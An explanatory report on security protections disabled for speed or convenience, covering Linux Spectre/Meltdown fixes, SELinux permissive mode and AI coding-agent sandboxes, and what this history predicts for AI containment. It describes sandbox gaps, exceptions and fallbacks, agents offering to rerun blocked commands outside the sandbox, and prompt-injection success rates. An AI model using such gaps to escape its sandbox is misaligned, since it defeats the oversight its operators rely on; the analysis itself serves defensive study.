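# Security protections switched off for performance, and what they predict for AI containment

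## What security protections cost and who can switch them off

Security protections limit what programs and people can read, change or reach on a computer system. Most have drawbacks, such as slowing the machine, using more memory, preventing an older program from running, or interrupting the user with a question. The companies that make software and the people who run it have often weakened a protection or switched it off to regain speed or convenience. AI companies and their customers now face a similar choice about AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands and using tools. Containment means all the technical limits on what such an agent can reach or change.

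### Mitigations and their price

Many protections are mitigations, which are changes to software or hardware that make a known kind of attack harder without removing its root cause. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation*, a guide to handling software flaws, follows the US Defense Department in using "remediation" for eliminating a flaw and "mitigation" for only reducing its impact.

Whether a protection counts as a security boundary or a mitigation affects how much priority vendors give to fixing it. Microsoft keeps a list of security boundaries in Windows, such as the one between ordinary programs and the kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls memory, devices and what programs may do). If someone finds a serious way through a boundary, Microsoft intends to issue a security update. It keeps a separate list of "defense-in-depth features or mitigations", which includes address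 randomisation, a technique that places a program at unpredictable locations in memory. If someone finds a way to bypass one of these, Microsoft does not issue an update by default.

Engineers usually express a protection's overhead, the extra time, memory or money it requires, as a percentage. Processor time gets most of the attention, but memory can matter as much. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) lists a memory overhead of 10–13% for Site Isolation, a browser feature that keeps websites in separate processes.

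Security protections can also break software and take work to configure. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that most database drivers cannot connect from inside the agent's restricted environment, even to an address the user has allowed. On recent versions of Ubuntu, a widely used edition of Linux, a user may have to write a security profile before that environment will start.

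Some protections also make people wait. Coding agents can stop and ask permission before they act, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, which can number in the hundreds per day. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests with an automated check, but the figures do suggest that users are interrupted often and rarely refuse.

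### How engineers measure overhead

The basic way to measure a protection's effect on performance is to run the same job on the same machine with the protection on and then off. ISC, which maintains the BIND name server, reports in *The Performance Effects of Meltdown Bug Mitigation on BIND 9* that compiling its software took 269 seconds without one protection and 273 seconds with it, about 1.5% longer.

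That protection was kernel page-table isolation, the Linux fix for Meltdown, a processor flaw disclosed in January 2018 along with the related flaw Spectre. It shows why one protection can slow different programs by different amounts. A page table is the map a processor uses to find a program's data in physical memory. Programs and the kernel used to share one map, with the kernel's part marked off limits, but Meltdown let a program read that part anyway. The fix keeps two maps. Whenever a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel to do something like read a file or send data, the processor swaps maps when it enters the kernel and again when it returns to the program.

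Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, timed one swap at 206 processor cycles on an older Intel chip, which makes about 412 extra cycles per call. The direct overhead is then roughly:

overhead ≈ (system calls per second × extra cycles per call) ÷ processor cycles per second

On a processor running at 3 billion cycles a second, a program that makes 1,000 calls a second loses about 0.01% of its time, one that makes 50,000 loses 0.7%, and one that makes a million loses 14%. Real losses are higher, because a swap can also wipe the processor's store of recent address lookups, and a program that uses a lot of memory must then redo many of them. Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix, measured a total loss of about 2% at 50,000 calls a second, according to The Register's *Meltdown's Linux patches alone add big load to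 CPUs* (2018). In *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions* (2018), Gregg reported losses of "anything from 1% to over 800%" across all the settings tested. Gregg expected Netflix's own servers to lose 0.1% to 6%, and less than 2% after tuning.

The slowdown also varies between whole workloads. Behrens ran several kinds of test with the default Linux fixes for this family of flaws switched on and off. With the fixes on, tests full of system calls ran more than 30% slower on older Intel chips. JavaScript in a browser, which needs some fixes of its own, lost 15–25% of its performance. Heavy computation that rarely calls the kernel usually ran within half a percent of its speed without the fixes. Reports of a 30% slowdown and of no noticeable change may therefore both be accurate.

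Datadog's *The Meltdown/Spectre Saga* reports that the patches raised total processor use by less than 1 percent on the average machine the company monitored. That average can hide much larger increases on individual machines. An administrator running one busy database could have seen such an increase, and the administrator is the person who can switch the patches off.

Measurements of a protection's overhead can be wrong. In ISC's first comparison, the name server responded about 8% faster with the protection on, which makes no sense as an effect of the protection. After 15 runs of each configuration, ISC's tester concluded that some unidentified variable was having a bigger effect than the protection. Tests on mostly idle machines can also hide overhead. A server that is busy only a tenth of the time can run a protection that uses a lot of processor time without serving fewer pages, so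 a test of pages served will show no overhead until traffic rises. *Benchmarking Crimes* (van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues, 2018) checked 50 published papers on security defences for 22 mistakes of this sort, including measuring running time and no other overhead. The papers averaged five mistakes each, and only one had none. A low published overhead is therefore weak evidence that a protection will have little overhead on operators' own systems.

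### Five events that people call turning it off

Suppose a small shop runs its web server on one Linux machine. The processor has a flaw, and the operating system comes with a fix that is on by default, meaning it stays on unless someone turns it off. The fix slows the shop's site by 5%. Any of the following could happen next.

| Event | At the shop | Who decides | Security lost |
|---|---|---|---|
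| Weaker default | The next version of the operating system comes with the fix off, and the shop installs it | The vendor, for all its customers | Yes, wherever the owner does nothing |
| Disabling | Pages load slowly during a sale, so the administrator switches the fix off | The operator | Yes, on that machine |
| Exception | The administrator exempts the database program and keeps the fix on for everything else | The operator | Yes, for one program |
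| Erosion | Someone rebuilds the machine from an old template that lacks the fix | Nobody | Yes, and nobody knows |
| Retirement | The shop buys a machine whose processor does not have the flaw, and the fix goes off | The vendor or the operator | No |

Operators are largely free to switch off security protections, and vendors often help them do it. Microsoft says administrators can disable security features in Windows. The Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* encourages administrators to work out which attacks matter on their machines and disable mitigations for the rest "in order to recoup system performance". Ubuntu's *MitigationControls* is more guarded, advising users to switch mitigations off only where they know and trust all the code that runs.

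Operators cannot always switch a protection off. In *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown*, Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2018) tested a supercomputer at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They found that even with every software fix off, an update to the processor's internal code slowed an image-processing job by 19% and a machine-learning job by 15%. Anyone who needed the update for another reason had to accept the slowdown.

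An exception is a rule that leaves a protection on in general but turns it off for one program, user or task. Depending on the program, a single line in a settings file can undo most of the protection. Claude Code, for example, lets users list commands that may run outside its restricted environment. Anthropic cautions that if such a command acts on a file the agent can edit, the agent can write anything into that file and then have it run with the user's full access.

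Erosion is the hardest of these to find. In Claude Code, for example, if a software package that the restricted environment needs is missing, the agent by default runs its commands outside that environment. A user who switched the protection on can therefore end up working without it. An administrator who thinks of it can change a setting so that the program does not start if the package is missing.

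Such a lapse might last for many months. *An analysis of performance evolution of Linux's core operations* (Ren et al., 2019) describes a debugging feature that was accidentally enabled in several Ubuntu kernels. It slowed every one of the paper's 28 tests by at least 50%, yet it took 11 months for anyone to switch it off. An error that removes a protection would, if anything, make machines faster, so users would have no slowdown to complain about.

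Protections that are off because the hardware no longer needs them should be counted separately from those switched off for performance. Newer processors have several of the 2018 flaws fixed in hardware, and Behrens found that overhead on the system-call tests had dropped from over 30% to under 3% on the latest Intel chips. Ubuntu's automatic setting applies page-table isolation only where the processor needs it, so a survey that counted every machine without it as unprotected would be badly wrong. People can also keep disabling protections out of habit after doing so has stopped improving performance. The hardware testing site Phoronix found in *The Peculiar State Of CPU Security Mitigation Performance On Intel Tiger Lake* that switching the fixes off made one newer laptop slower.

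### Sandboxes, approval prompts and training

The main way to contain an AI agent is a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the software inside can reach. Coding agents need one because they "routinely execute code that no human has reviewed" (*Sandlock*, 2026).

AI agents are also hard to confine. *Tracekit Box* (2026) illustrates this with an ordinary job, fixing a failing test. The agent needs network access to install packages, but it can also use that access to send data out. It needs credentials, such as the key to an online account, and it can send any credential it can read anywhere. It also has to hand back finished work, which gives it a way to change files that nobody checks. A sandbox that blocked all of this would be very safe but useless, so every working sandbox has gaps that someone chose to leave, and a user whose task is stuck has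 a reason to ask for another.

Coding agents differ in their default protections. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and can write only inside the current project. Its cloud version removes any secrets before the agent starts work. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, it covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, and it lets shell commands read most of the computer, including stored credentials, unless the user says otherwise. File limits and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that an agent under an attacker's influence could send out private keys if network access were unrestricted, and could break out of the sandbox and reach the network if file access were unrestricted.

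An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse the agent's next action, so its value depends on whether that person reads it and understands what the command will do. OpenAI says the sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, while the approval policy determines when it must ask. Vendors use the sandbox to replace some prompts, letting an agent act inside it without asking. Most of these products also offer a bypass mode, which turns off the prompts and in some cases the sandbox.

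A model's training to behave is a third safeguard, and nothing outside the model enforces it. Anthropic commissioned a test in which the firm Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. With prompts bypassed and no added safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attackers had tuned their instructions on an older Anthropic model, which makes the comparison between the companies less certain. Training still leaves attackers some chance of success, and that chance differs from model to model. The operating system enforces a sandbox on the running process, so the limit holds, in Anthropic's words, "regardless of what the model chose to run". A sandbox can still fail through a bug or a badly chosen exception.

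Written instructions to the agent don't enforce restrictions either. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) notes that only the model itself applies these instructions, and that text it reads later can override them.

### Whether the record carries over

The record of ordinary software is worth trying as a guide to whether companies and users will weaken AI containment. Pirch and colleagues argue that agents and operating systems face closely related problems, comparing the model to an untrusted user and the software around it to the kernel. When they tested four popular agents, several protections failed, and running the agents securely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration. Operators of ordinary systems have long had to put in the same kind of effort.

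The comparison also has weak points. Page-table isolation guards against an attacker, while an agent can misuse its access with no attacker involved. An agent, unlike a web server, can also take part in the decision to bypass a protection. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may propose running it again outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode it does not need anyone's approval to do so.

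A fair answer must also include cases where a protection stayed on. These are harder to collect because people write guides and forum posts about disabling protections, not about leaving the defaults alone. Linux still enables its main processor mitigations by default, despite encouragement to reconsider them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company requires its own staff's agents to stay inside the sandbox and denies them open-ended network access, although its engineers presumably find this as inconvenient as anyone else would. A theory about incentives that explains only why people switch protections off would fail to predict either case.

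## Spectre and Meltdown fixes in Linux, 2018 to 2026

Since January 2018, Linux developers have repeatedly had to decide how much speed to give up for protection against Spectre and Meltdown. They argued these decisions on public mailing lists, and researchers measured how individual fixes affected performance, so the decisions and the reasons for them are unusually easy to follow. The main fixes are still on by default. Developers have narrowed or removed some of the others and made the rest easier for operators to switch off.

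### How the attacks work

A processor often needs a value that has not yet arrived from memory. Instead of waiting, it predicts what the program will do next, mostly from what happened at the same point before, and keeps working. Engineers call this speculative execution, and it saves time when the prediction is right. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back, but any data it fetched on the wrong path stays in the cache, a small store of recently used data that is much faster to read than main memory.

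Spectre attacks use that leftover data to work out secrets. Behrens gives a simple example, in which the victim program contains these lines:

```
if (index < array_size)
    value = array2[array1[index] * 256];
```

The first line checks the index to stop the program from reading past the end of `array1`. An attacker who can choose the index repeatedly supplies valid ones until the processor predicts that the check will pass. The attacker then forces `array_size` out of the cache and supplies an index far beyond the end of the array. While the processor waits for `array_size`, it runs the second line. It reads a byte that the attacker is not allowed to see, say 65, and uses it to choose which block of `array2` to fetch. The processor soon detects the mistake and discards the result, but block 65 is now in the cache. When the attacker times a read of every block, block 65 comes back faster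 than the others, so the secret byte must be 65.

This is Spectre variant 1. Variant 2 uses indirect branches, which are jumps whose destination the program looks up as it runs. The processor keeps a table of where such jumps went before. An attacker who fills the table with misleading entries can make the kernel or another program speculatively run a piece of its own code that leaks data.

Meltdown is simpler than Spectre. When a program tried to read kernel memory, an affected chip fetched the value before it had finished checking whether the program had permission. The check then failed, but the value had already left a trace in the cache.

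Processors speculate to save time, so restricting speculation usually slows them down. To block variant 2, Linux developers replaced the kernel's indirect branches with retpolines, short instruction sequences that hold the processor in a harmless loop until it has determined the real destination. To block variant 1, Firefox adds an instruction before every JavaScript array access that prevents the processor from fetching the data until it has the array's length. Other fixes erase information the processor has stored about earlier work, which it must then rebuild.

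Performance affected the choice of fixes from the beginning. The first proposed fix for Spectre variant 2, IBRS, required the kernel to write to a control register every time a program called the kernel. Behrens reports that developers considered this too slow and settled on retpolines.

### Early measurements

*An analysis of performance evolution of Linux's core operations*, the most detailed early study, ran a set of small tests on 36 versions of Linux on the same Intel server, repeating each measurement 10,000 times. Whenever performance changed sharply, the researchers looked for the cause, disabled it and reran the test.

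Page-table isolation, the Meltdown fix, slowed the tests by 22% on average and small file reads by about 60%. Retpolines slowed half of the tests by more than 10%. The `poll` system call, which programs use to check whether any of their network connections has new data, slowed the most, by 89%. The test of `select`, a similar call, executed 31 indirect branches on average, and each retpoline added 30 to 35 cycles. Together they added roughly 1,000 cycles, which slowed the call by 68%.

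Those figures are for single kernel operations, and whole programs lost much less. The study also reports speed gains of up to 56% for Redis, a popular database, and up to about a third for two web servers, but the average gains were 19% for Redis and 6.5% and 10% for the web servers. These gains came from undoing 11 kernel changes, only four of which were security features, so it would be wrong to attribute them to security alone. One of the other changes was the debugging feature that Ubuntu had enabled by accident.

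Some of the overhead was avoidable. Nearly all of the indirect branches in the `select` test came from three places in the kernel's code. The researchers rewrote that code to check for the most common destinations and jump to them directly, since Spectre variant 2 cannot exploit direct jumps. This cut the slowdown from 68% to 5.7% with no loss of protection. Kernel developers had similarly reduced the overhead of page-table isolation by using a processor feature that labels stored address lookups, so that the processor no longer has to discard them at every swap. This cut the slowdown on the shortest read test from 113% to 47%. Behrens built an experimental kernel, Ward, that handles many system calls with only the current program's data mapped into memory, leaving little for speculation to leak. It eliminated as much as half the overhead on older processors. All of these improvements took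 skilled programmers a good deal of work, whereas switching a fix off takes a few seconds.

### STIBP in November 2018

For most of 2018, one gap stayed open on the many processors that use hyper-threading, also called SMT, which lets a single core run two streams of instructions at once. Linux could already clear the table of past jumps when a core switched between programs. *Taming STIBP* (Corbet, 2018) explains that this does not help when two programs share a core at the same time, because one can fill the table with misleading entries while the other is using it. Intel offered a processor mode called STIBP to prevent this.

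Jiri Kosina, a developer at SUSE Labs, wrote a patch that turned STIBP on for every process. Other developers accepted it for Linux 4.20 and copied it into four older versions. Users then reported that their machines had slowed down.

On 18 November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over its kernel, proposed removing the patch. He complained in *STIBP by default.. Revert?* (Torvalds, 2018) that nobody discussing it had mentioned how much it would reduce performance, which fell by 50% on some loads. He argued that the people most worried about security had already disabled hyper-threading, so STIBP did nothing for them. He wanted the kernel to pick a default that "doesn't kill performance", warn users once, and let "the crazy people" choose the slower setting.

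About an hour later, Kosina (2018) replied in *Re: STIBP by default.. Revert?* that his own benchmarks had been noisy and inconclusive, and recalled that Phoronix had reported losses of between 3% and 20%. He disputed that the threat was only theoretical. He had seen demonstrations in which JavaScript in one browser tab attacked another tab's private data, although the two tabs were not sharing a core. He had submitted the patch because Intel had provided neither code nor guidance for this problem in about a year. He argued that simply removing it would leave worried users with only the option of disabling hyper-threading, which might slow some workloads even more.

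In a second message, Torvalds said the default penalised "normal" people who "just want to get their work done". He asked whether Kosina had seen any realistic attacks on such users that the kernel should stop, and said it was up to browsers to deal with JavaScript.

Torvalds had a strong case on performance. He later said that STIBP was in practice a "go really slow" mode, because it disabled indirect branch prediction altogether. Corbet reports that, according to the developer Arjan van de Ven, Intel and AMD both recommended against turning it on by default, although Intel had apparently not written this down anywhere. But the argument about normal people leaves out the fact that people who don't follow security news never change the setting. They get whatever protection the default gives them, so Torvalds was deciding for them that the risk was small enough to ignore.

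The developers removed the patch from three of the four older versions. The fourth, 4.18, had stopped receiving updates, so anyone who stayed on it kept the slow setting. For Linux 4.20 they adopted a compromise, a set of 28 patches from several developers. It left STIBP off except for programs that enabled it and programs running under seccomp, a kernel feature that restricts which system calls a program can make. Ingo Molnar, another senior developer, promised to require performance measurements before accepting any future mitigation.

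### One switch for all the fixes

In 2019, Linux 5.2 made the fixes much easier to turn off. Until then, the owner of an Intel machine had to add five settings to the kernel's start-up options, with names such as `nopti` and `spec_store_bypass_disable=off`. Josh Poimboeuf of Red Hat replaced them with one, `mitigations=off`. Phoronix's *Spectre/Meltdown Mitigations Can Now Be Toggled With Convenient "mitigations=" Option* welcomed the change and called it surprising that users had waited a year and a half for it.

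The switch also applies to fixes that developers add later. An administrator who set it in 2019 to avoid the overhead of page-table isolation, and forgot about it, has also gone without the default software fixes for flaws that researchers found afterwards.

It is hard to say how many machines run with the fixes switched off. Larabel (2021), in *Is It Worthwhile Running Intel Alder Lake With mitigations=off?*, says only that "some Linux users" had resorted to this, particularly on Intel chips from 2018 or earlier.

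The new option also had a strict setting, `mitigations=auto,nosmt`, which keeps the fixes on and disables hyper-threading where a flaw requires it. The default, `auto`, leaves hyper-threading on. That leaves some chips exposed to another family of flaws, Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS), through which a program can pick up data from another program on the same core. Linux clears the affected buffers whenever the processor leaves the kernel, but on vulnerable chips only disabling hyper-threading gives full protection. Behrens writes that hyper-threading stayed on because developers considered the risk acceptable given the difference in performance. The developers of two other operating systems, OpenBSD and Google's ChromeOS, disabled it.

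Cloud companies have more reason to worry about these flaws, because they rent virtual machines on the same hardware to customers who don't know each other. Behrens found that the default fixes on a host changed performance inside a virtual machine by no more than about 3%, but those defaults leave hyper-threading on. Complete protection would require the host to clear several buffers very frequently and halt the neighbouring threads, according to a 2022 talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*. The speakers called the resulting slowdown "unacceptable" and proposed a design with less overhead.

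### Dropping the automatic fixes for sandboxed programs

Under the compromise of 2018, Linux automatically applied two fixes, STIBP and SSBD, to programs that sandboxed themselves with seccomp. Those programs could therefore run more slowly than ones that took no precautions. SSBD is a processor mode that blocks a shortcut for reading data the program has only just written. It guards against Speculative Store Bypass, a later relative of Spectre. When Behrens forced SSBD on for a set of heavy computations, it slowed one of them by as much as 34% on some processors. All of the default fixes together had slowed that program by less than 1%.

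In November 2020, Andrea Arcangeli, an engineer at Red Hat, proposed in the patch *x86: change default* that sandboxed programs should get these fixes only if they requested them (Arcangeli, 2020). His case rested partly on speed, but he also argued that the automatic fixes added very little security.

Arcangeli's main point was that STIBP is of little use on processors vulnerable to MDS. If hyper-threading is on, a hostile program in a seccomp sandbox can use MDS to steal data from other programs and the kernel, whether or not STIBP is on. If the owner disables hyper-threading to stop this, no two programs run on the same core at once, so STIBP is unnecessary. He therefore called it "very expensive window dressing".

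By his account, applying SSBD automatically was no more useful. SSBD mainly helps programs that compile code as they run, most importantly OpenJDK, which runs Java programs. OpenJDK did not use seccomp, so the automatic rule never covered it, and its developers had declined to request the fix. The standard tools for running containers (packaged programs that share one kernel) did use seccomp but had already opted out.

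Arcangeli also argued that the rule made cloud machines less secure. As soon as a virtual machine started an ordinary sandboxed program, its kernel wrote to the register that controls these fixes, and from then on every switch between the virtual machine and its host took longer. Most cloud providers avoided the slowdown by hiding the register from their customers. Hiding it also took away a different fix that slowed machines less, which clears the table of past jumps when the processor switches between programs.

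This is a good argument, though parts of it depend on the hardware. Behrens lists AMD's processors and the newest Intel ones in the study as not vulnerable to MDS, so the "window dressing" point does not apply to machines where an attacker cannot use MDS instead. Expecting programs that needed the fix to request it was also optimistic. Firefox constantly runs untrusted JavaScript, and it had SSBD only because it used seccomp. Behrens noted in January 2022 that no Firefox release had yet requested the fix, so the browser lost it on new kernels.

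The change took about a year to reach a release. Kees Cook, who maintains seccomp, included it in Linux 5.16. According to the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'seccomp-v5.16-rc1'*, Cook reasoned that owners had had enough time to adjust their defences and that it was "long overdue" to stop slowing down sandboxed programs.

Adam (2023) asked the kernel's maintainers to copy the patch into older versions after seeing a 30% improvement in Docker containers that did heavy computing and memory work. This is hard to reconcile with Arcangeli's statement that the main container tools had already opted out, though perhaps those containers used a configuration that had not opted out. The request contains no details of the tests, so the figure is best treated as one operator's experience.

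In October 2022 an engineer proposed adding the change to the long-term versions of Ubuntu, which companies often run for years. Thadeu Lima de Souza Cascardo of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, turned the proposal down for the time being in a message headed *NACK*, the kernel developers' word for a rejection (Cascardo, 2022). He had wanted someone to check that the programs on those versions would opt in or out correctly, and nobody had done this for snapd and LXD, two Canonical tools that run other software in isolation. The newest Ubuntu release already had the new default, and Cascardo did not object to the change itself, but he wanted to know beforehand which programs would lose protection.

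### How newer processors reduced the overhead

While developers were narrowing some fixes, new hardware made others unnecessary. Behrens tested five Intel and three AMD processors released between 2014 and 2021, switching off one fix at a time to measure how much each contributed to the slowdown. Behrens repeated every test until the margin of error was small, because the variation between single runs was about as large as the effect of the fixes. The study also appeared as *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek, 2022). The table shows how many processor cycles Linux's default fixes took on three generations of Intel server chips.

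| Work the fix adds | Broadwell (2014) | Cascade Lake (2019) | Ice Lake Server (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping page tables, each way (Meltdown) | 206 | not needed | not needed |
| Clearing buffers on leaving the kernel (MDS) | 610 | 458 | not needed |
| Protecting each indirect branch in the kernel (Spectre variant 2) | 28 | 0 | 1 |
| Clearing the table of past jumps between programs (Spectre variant 2) | 5,573 | 340 | 836 |

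Overhead on the system-call tests fell tenfold, mostly because newer chips don't need some of the fixes at all. Programs in a browser did not benefit in the same way. Checking array lengths before each access slowed a JavaScript test by about 4%, and a similar check on object types slowed it by about 6%. Every processor in the study still needed both checks. None of the manufacturers had removed the flaw behind SSBD either, and the slowdown from forcing that mode on was increasing with newer chips.

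The fix for a flaw called LazyFP made some programs faster. Linux had previously saved a program's floating-point data, which is used for calculations with decimals, only when necessary. To stop the flaw, it began saving that data every time it switched programs. This is often faster on modern processors, so users had little reason to complain about the change.

New hardware weakened the case for `mitigations=off`. Larabel found that by late 2021, Intel's Alder Lake chips handled most of the known flaws in hardware, so the switch affected only the software fixes for Spectre's two original variants and Speculative Store Bypass. People with old machines could still gain the most speed by turning the fixes off, but doing so also exposed them to the most flaws.

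### The graphics runtime decision of 2025

In mid-2025, Canonical and Intel agreed to remove Spectre fixes from Intel's Compute Runtime, the software that lets programs use an Intel graphics chip for general calculations. Canonical expected to start with Ubuntu 25.10, according to Club386's *Intel Arc GPUs gain 20% compute performance when disabling security mitigations*. The packages Intel published had already come without the fixes.

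The gain was up to 20%, but only for programs that use the OpenCL or Level Zero programming interfaces. Games were unlikely to run any faster, according to PC Gamer's *Security mitigations in Intel's GPUs rob up to 20% of their compute*.

The two companies' security teams argued that the fixes had become redundant. *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (Schneier, 2025) quotes their explanation that Linux already dealt with Spectre in the kernel, and that the runtime would warn people who used a modified kernel without those patches. In their view, a second set of fixes no longer gave "enough security impact to justify the current performance tradeoff". The proposal on Ubuntu's bug tracker, quoted by Fudzilla, added that there were "no known exploits".

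Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, agreed with the decision, but for a more general reason. He wrote that attacks of this kind are hard to get working, that it is not easy to extract useful data with them, and that attackers have much easier ways into a system.

The redundancy argument is reasonable as long as the kernel's fixes are on, but operators can switch those off too. Someone who starts Linux with `mitigations=off` and installs the new runtime has neither layer of protection. The companies at least treated the removal as a security decision, with a public proposal and approval from both security teams.

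Schneier's argument is easier to dispute. Clive Robinson, a commenter on his blog, replied that it assumes researchers have found and understood all attacks of this type. They had kept finding new ones since 2018, and Robinson saw no reason to think they had finished.

### Choosing fixes by type of attack

Linux developers also looked for an option between leaving every fix on and switching them all off. According to AMD's presentation *X86 Attack Vector Controls* (2024), the kernel was trying to handle about 15 speculation flaws, and few people understood them or knew when to worry about them. An administrator who wanted some speed back could spend days reading about each one, or could type `mitigations=off`.

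AMD responded by letting administrators describe how they use a machine. The Linux kernel documentation lists five routes an attack might take: from a program to the kernel, from one program to another, from a virtual machine to its host, from one virtual machine to another, and between two threads on the same core. An administrator who runs no virtual machines for strangers can switch off the fixes for both virtual machine routes and keep the rest. Developers assign each newly fixed flaw to these routes, so the administrator's earlier choice still applies. The kernel's *History log* for the documentation file shows that David Kaplan of AMD completed the controls in August 2025, during work on Linux 6.17, by extending them to a flaw that the first version had missed.

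All five sets of fixes are on by default where they are relevant, though the defaults for threads on a shared core do not disable hyper-threading. Some people were already making this kind of distinction by hand. One reader of Schneier's blog described an approach that seems sensible, keeping the fixes on a laptop used for browsing and turning them off on several powerful machines that never went online. Some of those machines gained up to 30% in performance.

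The controls can still mislead a careless user. The kernel can access all of the computer's memory, so a program that can read the kernel's data can also read every other program's. Turning off only the program-to-kernel fixes therefore also weakens the separation between programs. The documentation explains this, but also suggests that owners of single-user computers consider turning those fixes off. That suggestion assumes that a single user runs only trusted programs, which is not true of a developer who lets a coding agent install packages and run code that nobody has read.

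### Attacks up to 2026

In 2018, *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* concluded that most users faced a low risk of attack, and that the default fixes were probably the best balance between safety and speed. Later debates have mostly been about whether that risk was low enough to drop a fix. Torvalds asked for realistic attacks in 2018, and in 2025 Canonical pointed to the lack of known ones.

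Researchers have since made the attacks look more practical. In August 2026, two researchers at MIT found a way past the current protections on Intel and AMD processors. They exploited the few nanoseconds between when the processor clears its stored predictions and when it next uses them, according to *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026). They read the Linux password file in 18 minutes. AMD issued a fix, while Intel chose to pay the researchers a bounty.

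A month later, the research group VUSec published an attack called Branch Target Reuse, which bypasses the defences against variant 2 on Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Kovacs (2026) reports in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that it targets just-in-time compilers, which turn code into machine instructions while a program is running. Browsers and the Linux kernel both have them. Underhill (2026) describes in *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* how the researchers obtained the scrambled password of a machine's most powerful account. An attacker who has this can test guesses on another computer, with no limit on the number of tries.

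These were demonstrations by specialists, and they don't show whether criminals use such methods. They do weaken Schneier's claim that it is hard to get useful data out. They are also a reason to revisit the kernel documentation's statement that these flaws have "generally not been shown to be exploitable from browser-based sandboxes".

The MIT attack succeeded against processors with current protections, but getting past them took years of expert work. On a vulnerable machine with the fixes off, an attacker could use the original methods, which researchers published in 2018 and have explained in detail ever since. A sceptic could still conclude from the attack that the fixes are not worth their overhead, so its implications for someone deciding whether to keep them on are unclear.

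Owners of some newer kinds of processor are only now facing these decisions. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers in Germany and Belgium tested chips that use RISC-V, an open alternative to the designs of Intel and Arm, and found them vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants. The researchers read kernel memory from one chip at 338 bytes per second. At that speed, copying a gigabyte would take more than a month, but an attacker who knew where to look could copy a password or an encryption key in about a second. Software defences written for other processors do not carry over directly to RISC-V. Linux developers have accepted some patches, and RISC-V users will eventually have to decide how much speed to give up for them.

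## SELinux and the advice to turn it off

SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux) restricts what each program on a Linux machine can do. People usually turn it off because it has stopped some software from working and they don't know how to fix the problem, whereas operators who switched off the Spectre and Meltdown fixes mostly wanted speed. For years, makers of large business products have told customers to disable or weaken SELinux before installing those products. Android phones also use SELinux but have kept it on.

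### How a label blocks a web page

Linux traditionally lets a file's owner decide who can read it, and a program can do almost anything that the user who started it can do. An attacker who takes over the program gets the same access. SELinux adds mandatory access control, in which the kernel applies a central policy to every program, whatever a file's owner has allowed. The US National Security Agency released SELinux in December 2000, and Linux developers added it to the main kernel three years later, according to *Have You Driven an SELinux Lately?* (Morris 2008), a history by one of SELinux's developers.

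Under SELinux, every program and file has a label. The Apache web server runs with the label `httpd_t`, and web pages normally have the label `httpd_sys_content_t`. A policy rule lets `httpd_t` programs read `httpd_sys_content_t` files. If no rule allows an action, the kernel blocks it. An attacker who takes control of Apache through a bug can therefore read the website, but not users' private files.

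Red Hat's *Fixing analyzed SELinux denials* describes a common way for this to go wrong. An administrator puts a website in the folder `/srv/myweb` instead of the usual `/var/www/html`. Files in `/srv` get the label `var_t`, which Apache is not allowed to read, so visitors see a "Forbidden" error. The administrator checks the ordinary file permissions and finds nothing wrong with them. The explanation is in a separate audit log, in an entry roughly like this:

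```
avc: denied { read } comm="httpd" name="index.html"
scontext=system_u:system_r:httpd_t:s0
tcontext=system_u:object_r:var_t:s0 tclass=file
```

Someone who knows SELinux will look at the two labels and see the problem immediately. The repair takes two commands:

```
semanage fcontext -a -t httpd_sys_content_t "/srv/myweb(/.*)?"
restorecon -R /srv/myweb
```

The `semanage` command records that everything in the folder should have the web-page label, and `restorecon` puts that label on the files already there. An administrator who knows about labels can do this easily, but one who doesn't may spend hours on it, probably under pressure to get the site back up.

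The quicker fix is to type `setenforce 0`, which puts SELinux into permissive mode. Red Hat's *Changing SELinux to permissive mode* explains that SELinux then logs forbidden actions but doesn't block them. The website starts working at once. But the command applies to the whole machine, so SELinux also stops protecting every other program from attackers. The change lasts until the next restart, but editing one line in a settings file makes it permanent.

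Permissive mode lets administrators find out what a policy would block before enforcing it. They then have to remember to switch back to enforcing mode, and they may not notice if they forget, because the website still works. A compliance check may not catch the mistake either. Datadog's rule *Ensure SELinux is Not Disabled*, for example, accepts both permissive and enforcing mode.

Administrators can avoid turning SELinux off if they know about two narrower options. They can make a single program permissive and keep enforcement on for the rest of the machine. They can also use the policy's on-off switches, called booleans, for common needs such as letting a file server reach users' home folders.

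### Broken programs and slow labelling

Fedora Core 2, the first Linux distribution with official SELinux support, came out in May 2004 with a policy that tried to restrict nearly everything. Morris writes that many applications failed unexpectedly. Sometimes SELinux had caught a programming error, but people generally considered the policy too strict. Six months later, Fedora Core 3 restricted only the most critical programs, mainly those that accept connections from the network. The developers could then turn SELinux on by default. They added programs to the policy gradually, and by April 2008 it covered several hundred.

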